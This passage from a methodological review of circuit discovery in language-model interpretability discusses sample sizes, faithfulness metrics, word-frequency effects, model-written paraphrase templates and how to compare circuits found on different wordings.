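For the 95th percentile, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula requires 1,282 samples, and the value to quote is the 1,231st smallest. With a margin of 0.04, it requires only 59 samples, and the value to quote is the largest. The chance that all 59 lie below the true 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. This bound is looser, since the largest of 59 values may be well above the 95th percentile. Bounding rare failures takes far more data. For the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005, the formula requires 31,236 samples.

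The confidence formula assumes independent samples. Crossing a thousand clean prompts with a thousand corrupted ones doesn't give a million independent pairs, because each prompt appears in a thousand of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and suggest counting the set as 1,000 samples, which is pessimistic. That gives 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01. For the matched run, they drew the million pairs independently, so the formula applies to all of them.

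A bound of this kind covers only the prompts that the generator can produce, so a bound from a list of eight objects doesn't apply to a ninth. It also doesn't limit how badly the circuit can do on the worst 5% of prompts, which matters for large filler pools. In a pool of 1,000 names, each name is the correct answer in 0.1% of prompts, so a circuit could fail on every prompt for 30 of those names without moving the 95th percentile much. Scoring each name separately is a better way to find such names than random sampling, which needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a given name as the answer even once.

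### Extreme scores that come from small denominators

Miller and colleagues also urged researchers to report worst cases alongside averages. When they computed the IOI circuit's faithfulness separately for each prompt, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A good average might therefore result only from very high and very low scores cancelling out.

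Many of the extreme scores come from dividing by a full-model logit difference close to zero, though. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is 0.45 below the full model's on each of two prompts. If the model's is 3.50 on the first, the circuit's is 3.05, and its faithfulness is 3.05/3.50 = 0.87. If the model's is only 0.05 on the second, the circuit's is −0.40, and its faithfulness is −0.40/0.05 = −8.

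The example also shows why the order of averaging matters. The mean of the two ratios is about −3.6, which looks like a severe failure. Adding up the scores before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.65/3.55, or 0.75.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced most of the extreme values to this cause. They searched for a separate circuit for every prompt instead of using one averaged over many prompts, but scores still varied wildly. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, where the model chooses between singular and plural verbs, faithfulness was off by 20 (a perfect score is 1), while most prompts from the same template did well. The bad scores tended to occur where the full model showed only a small effect, whereas the plain difference between circuit and model was usually larger where the effect was larger. These trends held across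 templates for subject–verb agreement, IOI and greater-than, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

They conclude that the variation is mostly benign and recommend adding up the scores before dividing. The advice is sensible, but their own explanation suggests the variation is less benign than they conclude. They find that a few important edges account for much of the model's effect when it is large, whereas a small effect is spread over more edges. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore captures a smaller share of a weak effect, which is a separate problem from dividing by a small number.

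Summing first also weights each prompt by the size of the model's effect on it, so fillers on which the model barely does the task hardly count. If those are the rare names that the larger pool was meant to add, the summary score will hide the results on them. Reporting the plain difference next to the ratio for each filler avoids both problems.

None of this undermines the KL results, because KL divergence has no denominator that shrinks when the model's preference is weak. In all ten of the worst matched IOI pairs, the full model also clearly favored the correct name over the repeated one, by at least 2.3 logits (odds of about 10 to 1), so a circuit that reverses that preference fails under either measure.

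KL divergence becomes infinite if a probability in its denominator rounds to zero, and a single infinite value makes the whole average infinite. Wu and colleagues had this problem with Pythia-160M and left KL out of their main results, although they report that their KL experiments led to the same conclusions.

### Whether new words produce a new circuit

All the tests so far keep the circuit fixed and change the words. When a new search with other words returns a different circuit, some of the difference comes from the discovery method rather than from how the model treats those words.

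Wu and colleagues took about 10,000 prompts per task, drew four subsets of 1,000 and looked for a circuit in each. They had found that different templates tend to produce different circuits, so they kept templates separate and changed only the fillers between subsets. EAP-IG, the gradient method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, gave noticeably different circuits from one subset to the next. A modified version called CEAP gave circuits that overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

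The modification is small. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps. Let $a^k$ be an activation after step $k$, and $g^k$ the gradient of the performance measure with respect to that activation. The scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, so an activation can score highly even if it changes mostly in steps where the output isn't responding to it. CEAP weights each gradient by how much the activation changed in that step, so changes that don't affect the output add nothing to the score. The circuits CEAP finds are more stable but not consistently more faithful.

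### Rare words and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of whether the circuit depends on the fillers. They varied how common the words were and used a copying task in which meaning plays no role, so any word can go in any slot. Each prompt lists five unrelated words, a target word and ten more words, then repeats the first five. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repetition with five random words from the same pool.

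The researchers studied five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models' training text is public, so they could count exactly how often each word occurs in it. They sorted words into four frequency bands, with about 1.3 to 4.5 occurrences per million tokens in the lowest and about 54 to 186 in the highest. Every word is a single lowercase token, and each band has 703 words with the same mix of lengths. A control condition draws from all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each model, they ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search from Conmy and colleagues, three times per condition with new words each time. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU hours.

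Circuits from different bands differed only slightly more than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, average edge overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. Across the five models, this gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032. It was statistically reliable, but far smaller than the differences that appear when ACDC is rerun on new words from the same band. Anyone who had extracted only one circuit per band would have seen two circuits that shared little more than a third of their combined edges, and could easily have taken them for two mechanisms.

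Bayat Makou and colleagues then checked whether the differences affected what the circuits do. They started with the edges present in all five conditions and added those found only in one band's circuit. If those extra edges handled, say, rare words, they should help mainly on rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the extra edges helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. This pattern is called "phantom specialization" because the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in function.

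The edges common to all five conditions kept, by themselves, 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Including every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models above 70 million parameters. Results for the 70-million-parameter model are harder to interpret throughout, since it gets only 30% of the rarest-band prompts right even with nothing ablated.

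The researchers also took the internal state at the last word of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another frequency band. In the larger four models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. The one effect of frequency was that the models settled on rare words later, at 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words.

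Transfer between bands was less even than it appears from the summary figures. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of the more common words right, while circuits from the two more common bands got only 72% of the rarer words right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits from rare words were somewhat larger and contained most of the edges that the others used. But a circuit that loses that much accuracy on rarer words doesn't fully explain how the model copies them, so a circuit found only on common words needs a separate test on rare ones.

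The failures were also less systematic than those of the IOI circuit with kisses and necklaces. In the four larger models, no test prompt made every circuit fail, and prompts that were hard for one circuit were no more likely than chance to be hard for others from the same band. The words a circuit got wrong seem to have depended largely on which circuit ACDC happened to return.

### Could the study have missed a real difference?

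Researchers who report no difference have to show that their method could have found one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a test case with a known answer. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and a single token at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLPs.

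The same procedure detected the split in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. This check is useful but easy, because attention heads and MLPs are different kinds of component, whereas two mechanisms in a pretrained model might both run mainly through attention heads and share many of them.

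The test on the copying task had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are approximate because the 15 comparisons per model share circuits and data. Band-specific edges helped their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than they helped other bands, a statistically significant difference in every model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this remainder to resample ablation, since it disappeared with zero ablation and was no longer significant with mean ablation. That argument is weaker than it sounds. Zero ablation made the three largest models fail almost completely, which left little accuracy to compare. With mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but too noisy to be significant. A small real difference between bands remains possible, but not one as large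 as the difference between the two rules in the control task.

They repeated the core of the study on subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". Three of the frequency bands had enough nouns to match for length, with 117 singular–plural pairs each. Band-specific edges again helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own, and the edges shared by most conditions again recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Only one of the five models showed a significant same-band advantage, of 1.9 points. Circuits from rare words were not consistently larger this time, and in four of the five models circuits from common words transferred better. The advantage of discovering circuits on rare words may therefore be specific to the copying task.

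### Edge-level and source-level scores

All of these transfer results depend on strict, edge-level evaluation, in which only the edges in the circuit carry information from the clean prompt. Source-level evaluation is more lenient because it keeps all of a component's outgoing edges intact if at least one is in the circuit. For example, a head with one selected edge and 50 unselected ones keeps all 51.

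Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the edges common to all five conditions. Source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points, from about 12% to about 97%, in the largest. An incomplete set of edges that fails on most prompts can therefore look nearly perfect under source-level evaluation. If a researcher compared fillers with such a lenient test, every group of words might score well because so much of the model was still running.

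A more lenient test can give a lower score. When Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit, ablating whole heads gave a lower percentage than ablating edges, even though it leaves more connections intact. A circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's, but accuracy on the copying task has much less room to rise because the larger models already get over 90% of prompts right.

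## Paraphrased templates written by language models

Rewording the sentence around the names tests things that longer word lists can't, such as whether the circuit still works when "gave" becomes "handed" or when the two mentions of John move further apart. Writing dozens of rewordings by hand is tedious, so some researchers have language models do it. These rewordings nearly always read well, but they can change the meaning, make the task harder, or alter details that the experiment needs to keep fixed.

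### Rewriting each prompt, or writing templates once

The simplest procedure is to give a language model each finished prompt and ask for several versions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) did this with benchmark questions, asking for five numbered paraphrases that keep the meaning, avoid negations and keep questions as questions.

Free rewriting can introduce a different error into each prompt, so every rewrite needs a check. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) automates part of this check for maths problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrites each problem, a program compares the numbers in the two versions, and if they differ, Gemini tries again.

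*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write nine versions of each question in two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC Challenge. Free rewriting is fairly safe there, because the corrupted prompt replaces the whole question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keeps only the options. It is riskier in IOI, where the clean and corrupted prompts must match in everything except one name. The paper's "paraphrases" of an IOI prompt are nine other prompts from the same dataset, so its IOI results don't test new wordings.

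In the other procedure, the language model writes only the templates, and an ordinary script fills their empty slots. A person can then read every template, which would be impractical with 100,000 separately rewritten prompts.

### How Claude's templates became a dataset

Zhang and colleagues describe their template procedure in an appendix to *Beyond Patching*. They needed rewrites for twelve tasks to find circuits without corrupted prompts. For each task, they gave Anthropic's Claude the original clean and corrupted prompts and a list of rules. Claude drafted the templates and wrote the scripts that check the rules. Zhang and colleagues then read each template for fluency and meaning, and edited or rejected the ones that failed. Finally, a script filled the slots and stopped with an error if any pair of prompts broke a rule.

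Most prompts have five rewrites, but IOI prompts have 15 because the researchers also used that task to study how many rewrites their method needs. The IOI data starts from seven base templates, including one about people working somewhere and one about an argument.

The five rules, which Zhang and colleagues call hard invariants, are these:

1. The clean rewrite ends in the same token as the original clean prompt.
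2. The critical word, such as a name or a capital city, occurs as often as in the original.
3. The clean and corrupted rewrites differ only where the original pair did, and by the same words.
4. The wording around the slots doesn't give away the answer. A profession, for example, can't appear there if the model has to predict a profession.
5. The wording doesn't attribute the statement to a new source, such as a narrator, journalist, biographer or archive.

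The first rule ensures that the model still predicts the same kind of word at the end. In IOI, the second keeps John in the sentence twice, which the task requires. To enforce the third, the script splits each prompt into the text before the slot, the slot, and the text after it. The text before and after the slot must match byte for byte between the clean and corrupted versions.

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for using fixed templates. A language model that rewrites prompts one at a time can't guarantee that the clean and corrupted versions stay identical outside the slot, since even strong models swap in pronouns or reorder phrases. A script can check fixed templates against hard rules. It can also search them for forbidden words, such as the 50 or more names of countries, nationalities, languages and continents banned from one task.

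The last two reasons are weaker than the first. A program can search a free rewrite for forbidden words as easily as it can search a template, and reject the rewrite if it finds one, as the maths study does with numbers. Even the first reason can be worked around by letting the model rewrite a prompt with placeholders and inserting the clean and corrupted names afterwards. The strongest argument for templates may be that people can inspect them. If each of the seven IOI base templates has its own 15 rewrites, a person could read all 105 sentences in an afternoon.

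### One prompt in five wordings

Zhang and colleagues list the operations they applied to IOI sentences, including moving the location to the front, adding a cleft ("It was at the store that..."), splitting the sentence and turning a clause into a possessive phrase. The table shows the results of applying these operations to the prompt about Mary and John, with distances measured in GPT-2 tokens.

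| Operation | Prompt | First "John" to second | Second "John" to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | 6 | 4 |
| Fronting | At the store, where Mary and John had gone, John gave a drink to | 4 | 4 |
| Cleft | After Mary and John went out, it was at the store that John gave a drink to | 10 | 4 |
| Sentence split | Mary and John visited the store. John then handed a drink to | 5 | 5 |
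| Possessive | Following Mary and John's trip to the store, John gave a drink to | 7 | 4 |

All four rewrites follow the rules. Each ends in "to", contains "Mary" once and "John" twice, and becomes a valid corrupted prompt when "Bob" replaces the second "John". None contains a hint about the answer or a new source. A version ending in "where he gave a drink to" would fail, because the pronoun removes the repeated name that the task depends on.

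The rules don't cover meaning, though. The template "When Mary and John went to the store, John refused to give a drink to" passes all five, and only someone reading it would notice that the meaning has changed.

The four acceptable rewrites also change several things, including the distance between the two mentions of John, which ranges from 4 to 10 tokens. The IOI circuit relies heavily on the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues' test with longer openings doesn't cover these rewrites because it kept the distance between the mentions fixed. A researcher can test distance separately by inserting a neutral phrase such as "late in the afternoon" between the mentions and changing nothing else.

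The possessive also changes the token after John's name, where the previous token heads store their information about him. That token is normally a word such as "went", but here it is "'s". Swapping the names to get BABA order gives "John and Mary's trip", where "and" follows "John" and the possessive is on "Mary". A difference between the two name orders could therefore come from the possessive. The type of apostrophe matters too, because GPT-2's tokeniser makes one token of "'s" with a straight apostrophe and three with a curly one.

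The split sentence begins with a name. GPT-2 has different tokens for "Mary" at the start of a text and "Mary" after a space, and the correct answer is the token with the space. In BABA order, the prompt would begin with "John", so the two mentions of the repeated name would be different tokens. A rule that counts names as strings of letters would not detect the difference. Starting the sentence with a word such as "Yesterday" avoids the problem.

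Zhang and colleagues replace the verb "gave" with "handed", "passed", "offered" or "presented". These verbs are all rarer than "gave" and fit fewer objects. In their example prompt, Lauren decides to give a kiss, but a kiss can't be handed to someone. Each new verb therefore needs checking against the object list. "Offered" also leaves open whether the other person accepted.

The cleft sentence "It was at the store that John gave a drink to" presupposes that John gave somebody a drink and presents the location as new information. "Her" may therefore be a more natural continuation than "Mary", which would lower the probability of "Mary" without necessarily changing the logit difference between the two names. Recording both measures for each wording would show whether this happens.

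More wordings also make mean ablation harder, because it needs a separate average for each template and position. With 105 wordings in two name orders, 1,000 reference prompts leave fewer than five for each average, and an average over so few prompts still depends on the individual names in them. Resample ablation avoids this problem because the corrupted prompt has the same wording as the clean prompt it is paired with.

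### Frames that seem to break the rules

Some prompts are too short to reword much. A prompt for subject–verb agreement may be just "The song the ministers admire". *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* left this task out of its paraphrasing experiments because the prompts are so simple. Zhang and colleagues instead put the sentence inside a longer one that begins, for example, "The novel records that..." or "In the novel, ...". For each prompt, they pick one of twelve settings, such as the novel, and write it in five grammatical forms.

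The settings include a biographer's account, a narrator's account and an archival note, three sources that the fifth rule forbids. The Country–Capital task has a similar list, which includes a journalist's column. But the appendix states that every pair passes every rule, with no exception for these tasks. Descriptions of three other tasks repeat the ban on outside sources, so perhaps the check ran only on some tasks, or looked for particular words that the final templates avoid.

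Two of the five agreement frames may also conflict with the fourth rule. "It is recorded in the novel that..." and "What the novel records is that..." both contain "is". In the simplest version of the agreement task, the model has to choose between "is" and "are", so these frames already include one of the two answers. The word appears in both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so it can't create the difference between them, but it could raise the score for "is" in both. The frames also add an irrelevant singular noun, "novel".

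The third rule can force bad grammar. One rewrite turns "These students" into "All of these students". If everything around the slot must match, "This student" in the corrupted prompt becomes "All of this student".

Claude wrote both the templates and the checks, so a misreading of a rule could affect both. As a safeguard, a researcher can deliberately add templates that break each rule, then run the script to see whether it catches all of them. Someone other than the template writer, or at least a different model, should write the checks.

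### Whether the meaning survives

Several recent studies have measured how often model-written paraphrases keep their meaning, mostly for benchmark questions. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) has the clearest comparison of paraphrasing models. It generates questions about scientific data from templates, then has a language model make them sound more natural. The researchers checked 50 paraphrases from each of three models by hand.

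| Writing model | Same meaning | Unambiguous | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 68% | 96% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 80% | 94% |

Fluency was a poor sign of validity. Almost all of Gemma's paraphrases were fluent, but more than a third changed the meaning. Larger models weren't reliably better either, since the largest did worst. With only 50 paraphrases per model, the margins of error are wide (roughly 48% to 74% for Gemma's score and 87% to 99% for GPT-OSS's), but the difference between those two models is real.

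Filtering paraphrases helps. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) screened its paraphrases with language models, then had people check about 1,250 of the remaining pairs. Agreement was above 92% on all four datasets and at least 95% on three. Even at these rates, errors add up when each prompt has several rewrites. If 95% of rewrites are valid and the errors are independent, only 77% of prompts with five rewrites will have all five valid.

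Some errors would also pass a check on names or numbers. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited all 400 of its paraphrases and found that changes in meaning were rare, but six paraphrases stopped mid-sentence and some stated a result that the model was supposed to work out. In one original problem, a person had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them, and the paraphrase mentioned "the remaining 3". An IOI rewrite would have the same flaw if it said that John gave a drink to his companion and then asked for the companion's name.

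The closest case to an IOI template is in *Say It Another Way* (2025), where models reworded prompts with slots for names. Human annotators marked several kinds of error. In one, a model told to change the prepositions followed the instruction but produced unnatural English, turning a family with young kids into "The family alongside young kids".

Studies differ in what they ask the people or models who check the rewrites. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students compared each question with its paraphrase and decided whether the paraphrase had added, removed or changed anything that matters to the answer. The validator in *The Wording Effect* (2026) judges whether someone who saw only the rewrite would reach the same answer. The second test is closer to what a language model faces, since the model never sees the original. But it would accept "John refused to give a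 drink to", because the answer is still Mary. Checking IOI templates both ways takes little work when there are only about a hundred.

A bad template affects more prompts than a bad free rewrite, which affects only one. If one template out of 15 is bad, it affects a fifteenth of the data, always in the same direction. It is also much easier to find, because its scores will look odd as a group.

### When the full model does worse

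A valid paraphrase can still be harder for the model. If GPT-2 small does poorly on a wording, a low faithfulness score might mean either that the circuit is missing something or that there is little behaviour to reproduce.

Wording can affect accuracy a great deal. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, on several versions of each prompt. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst versions ranged from 3 percentage points for one Qwen model to 92 for a DeepSeek model. On the science questions in ARC Challenge, it ranged from 5 to 57 points. Accuracy did not consistently vary less in larger models. These gaps overstate the effect of paraphrasing alone, because some versions also reordered the instructions or added worked examples.

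A new wording is not always harder. *The Wording Effect* tested eight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and found that rewording raised some scores and lowered others. A set of paraphrases can therefore have the same average accuracy as the original prompts even if many individual answers changed.

The scoring method can cause an apparent drop in accuracy. One of Karmakar and Chatterjee's prompt versions asked models to reason before answering, and accuracy on ARC Challenge appeared to drop by 72% to 88%. The scorer read only the first character of the output, which now came from a word like "Let" or "First". Searching the same outputs for the final answer recovered about 94% of the loss on average. Greedy accuracy on IOI has a similar weakness, since it falls whenever a rewrite makes "the" or "her" the most likely next word.

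To test whether difficult wording explains a circuit's apparent failures, researchers can measure the full model's logit difference and accuracy on every wording before running the circuit, and publish them next to the circuit's. They can then compare faithfulness among wordings on which the full model does about equally well. If the apparent failures disappear in that comparison, the difficulty of the wording probably explains them.

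### Keeping only the rewrites that work

Using the model under study to filter out hard wordings biases the test set toward prompts that suit that model, just as filtering fillers this way does.

How serious this is depends on what the researcher removes. Rai and colleagues include a model in a task only if it does the task with reasonable accuracy, so GPT-2 small appears in only two of their four tasks. This limit is easy to see, and readers won't think the study covers GPT-2 small on the other two. Dropping individual wordings within a task is harder to notice, and it can turn a claim about IOI into a claim about only the easy phrasings of IOI.

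To explain a model's answer to one particular question, Wu and Barez build several circuits and select one by its own score. They compute edge scores from the question and from each of its nine rewrites, build a circuit from each set of scores, run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one that scores highest. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model exactly and 0 if it misses by at least the full difference in the model's output between the clean and corrupted prompts. On MMLU, the chosen circuits score about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model. Circuits built from the original question alone need about 200,000 edges to do as well.

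The best of ten scores will be higher than a typical one. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Luck can't explain the whole result, because Wu and Barez also took the best of ten random circuits on astronomy questions, and those scores stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. The procedure suits their purpose of finding some small circuit that works for one question. It would provide no evidence that circuits survive rewording, because it ignores nine of the ten circuits.

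For a robustness test, researchers should choose which templates to keep before running the model under study. If they have to filter templates by the model's performance, they can filter with one set of names and measure faithfulness with another. This keeps chance success on particular names from affecting the result, but the remaining templates are still biased towards easy wordings, so the paper should also report results for the discarded ones.

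### The habits of a single writer

Fifteen rewrites from one model may be less varied than they look. The operations that Zhang and colleagues list recur across tasks. Clefts appear in IOI, one of the gender tasks and both number tasks, and related constructions ("What the novel records is...") appear in the agreement and capital-city tasks. People write clefts, but seldom in one sentence out of five. A circuit could do badly on this set because of a few bookish constructions and still work on nearly everything people write. A circuit that does well on the set could also fail on a casual wording that Claude didn't generate.

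Zhang and colleagues do provide one measure of variety, based on the model's gradients. For each prompt, they calculate the gradient, or how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters. Then they divide the average distance between the gradients of two rewrites of the same prompt by the average distance between the gradients of different prompts. On GPT-2 small, this ratio is 0.57 for IOI, 0.81 for a task about coloured objects and 0.13 for the simplest agreement task. So, on average, rewording an IOI prompt changes the gradient a little over half as much as switching to a different prompt.

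The ratios are hard to compare between tasks. All five rewrites of an agreement prompt share one setting, such as a novel or a podcast, while other prompts have other settings. The change of setting therefore counts as a difference between prompts, which lowers the ratio. Averaging raises every ratio, because the distances between prompts use gradients averaged over five rewrites, and averages lie closer together than single gradients do.

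More rewrites from the same source seem to add little. Zhang and colleagues tested how well their method ranked the 26 known IOI heads. Its average precision was 0.68 with two rewrites per prompt and 0.65 with 15. They suggest that rewrites beyond a small number bring no new task-relevant variety. Wu and Barez also found diminishing returns from additional paraphrases, which they attributed to redundancy. Neither result shows whether rewrites by a different writer would have added more.

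To test whether one writer's templates are varied enough, a researcher could give the same instructions to two or three unrelated language models and several people, and label each template with its writer. If a circuit's faithfulness varies more between writers than among one writer's templates, a test set from a single writer is too narrow. The templates have to pass the same check on meaning before this comparison. Otherwise, the mistakes of a writer as error-prone as Gemma was in the science questions would look like added variety.

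A quicker check is to have a script record each template's opening word, main verb, number of sentences and distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, then count how often each value occurs. If most of the 105 IOI wordings share a few values, more requests to the same model probably won't help, and the researcher should ask for specific missing combinations.

### Counting rewrites as evidence

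Effective sample size matters as much when rewriting a template as when filling one in. The 105 IOI wordings come from only seven base templates, so at worst they amount to seven independent pieces of evidence.

The base template may not be the right way to group the rewrites, however. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for individual prompts cluster by template, but a possessive rewrite of the sentence about working may have more in common with other possessives than with its own base. A study can test this because most operations can apply to most base templates. It can arrange the faithfulness scores in a grid with base templates as rows and operations as columns. If the scores differ mainly between rows, the study has about seven independent wordings. If they differ mainly between columns, the number of operations limits the number of independent wordings, so 15 rewrites built from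 six operations count as six.

The data should be split by the same grouping. A random split puts "John gave a drink to" in the discovery set and "John handed a drink to", with the rest of the sentence unchanged, in the evaluation set, so the circuit is tested on wordings almost identical to those used to find it. Holding out whole base templates is a stricter test. Holding out a whole operation, such as every cleft, is a different test, which a circuit could easily fail even if it passes the first.

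## Comparing the circuits found on different wordings

A researcher can find a circuit for each wording of a task and check whether the circuits consist of the same edges. In some studies, rewording hardly changed the circuit, but in another, templates for a single task gave circuits with almost no edges in common. Most of this disagreement seems to come from differences in what the researchers counted as a rewording and how they compared the circuits.

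### How much two circuits differ anyway

Circuits found on two batches of prompts differ even when the batches share the same wording and only the names and objects change. A difference between circuits found on two wordings therefore doesn't by itself show that the wording matters. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit on IOI prompts with the usual wording and another on prompts that move the location to the front ("At the store, where Mary and John had gone, ..."), and their edge overlap is 0.60. The overlap between two batches with the same wording might also be about 0.60.

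The experiment therefore needs several circuits per wording. The researcher draws a few separate batches of prompts for each wording, finds a circuit on each batch, and averages the overlap over pairs of circuits with the same wording ($J_{\text{same}}$) and over pairs with different wordings ($J_{\text{diff}}$). The effect of rewording is then

$$J_{\text{same}} - J_{\text{diff}}$$

With $J_{\text{diff}}$ at 0.60, the effect is negligible if $J_{\text{same}}$ is 0.62 and large if it is 0.95.

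All the batches should have the same number of prompts, and all the circuits the same number of edges. Each batch should also have newly drawn fillers. If both wordings use the same 200 sets of names and objects, so that only the wording changes, then circuits for different wordings share fillers while circuits for the same wording don't. This makes the effect of rewording look smaller than it is.

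Each circuit appears in several pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence for a difference. A permutation test works better. It shuffles the wording labels among the circuits and counts how often a random labelling gives a difference at least as large as the real one. With five circuits for each of two wordings, there are 126 ways to split the ten circuits into two groups of five, so the real split would have the largest difference by chance less than 1% of the time.

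### Paraphrases that barely change the circuit

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG many times on altered versions of their data, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them instruction-tuned. For some runs they used bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from a dataset at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. For others they produced new datasets with the same generator or replaced prompts with paraphrases. The average edge overlap was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases.

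Going by those averages, paraphrasing disturbs a circuit less than resampling does, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts' meaning and style. But the averages cover different tasks. Subject–verb agreement counts towards the first two and not the third, because the researchers didn't paraphrase those prompts. Five combinations of model and task have all three figures:

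| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama (instruction-tuned), IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama (instruction-tuned), greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mean of the five | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The mean for paraphrases is still slightly higher than the mean for new datasets, but only because of the last combination. Without it, the means are 0.79 for paraphrases and 0.81 for new datasets. Paraphrasing seems to have changed these circuits about as much as drawing new prompts did.

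The bootstrap column is harder to explain. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an edge's score across prompts, the difference between its average scores in two new datasets of $n$ prompts has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$. The variance is about the same for two bootstrap samples of $n$ prompts, because the bootstrap is meant to imitate new data. A gap as wide as 0.43 to 0.75 therefore suggests that the datasets differed in size or source. The IOI data came from two sources, a ready-made dataset from Hanna and colleagues and the original generator from Wang and colleagues. The circuits also differed in quality. On IOI, circuits for the base Llama model made a different prediction from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs, but on only about 15% in the other two kinds of run. The new datasets are probably the fairer baseline for the paraphrases.

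Méloux and colleagues don't explain how they made the paraphrases or how much they differed from the original prompts. The changes could range from replacing "gave" with "handed" to restructuring every sentence. The high overlap may only mean that the rewording was light.

They also propose a minimum standard for calling a circuit stable, which they stress is tentative: a mean overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets it, with an overlap of 1.00, and that circuit is a single edge under most of the settings they tried. The standard is stricter for small circuits. Two 20-edge circuits can differ in two edges each and still pass, with an overlap of 18/22, or 0.82, but two seven-edge circuits (a typical size for the base Llama model on IOI) fail if they differ in just one edge each, with an overlap of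 6/8, or 0.75.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text on a scale from 1 to 5. They found the circuits with a version of EAP that also scores connections between token positions. The lighter rewording changed "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The heavier one also renamed the labels in front of the text, so that "Premise" and "Hypothesis" became "Statement A" and "Statement B".

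For a baseline, they split the data for each task into two random halves, found a circuit on each half, and repeated this ten times. These are the edge overlaps for the 100 highest-scoring edges:

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of two sentences | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
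| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of two sentences | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling does. This holds on average, but individual rows range from 0.18 below the baseline to 0.21 above it. In the Gemma grammar row, the original and reworded circuits are much more similar than circuits from two halves of the original data.

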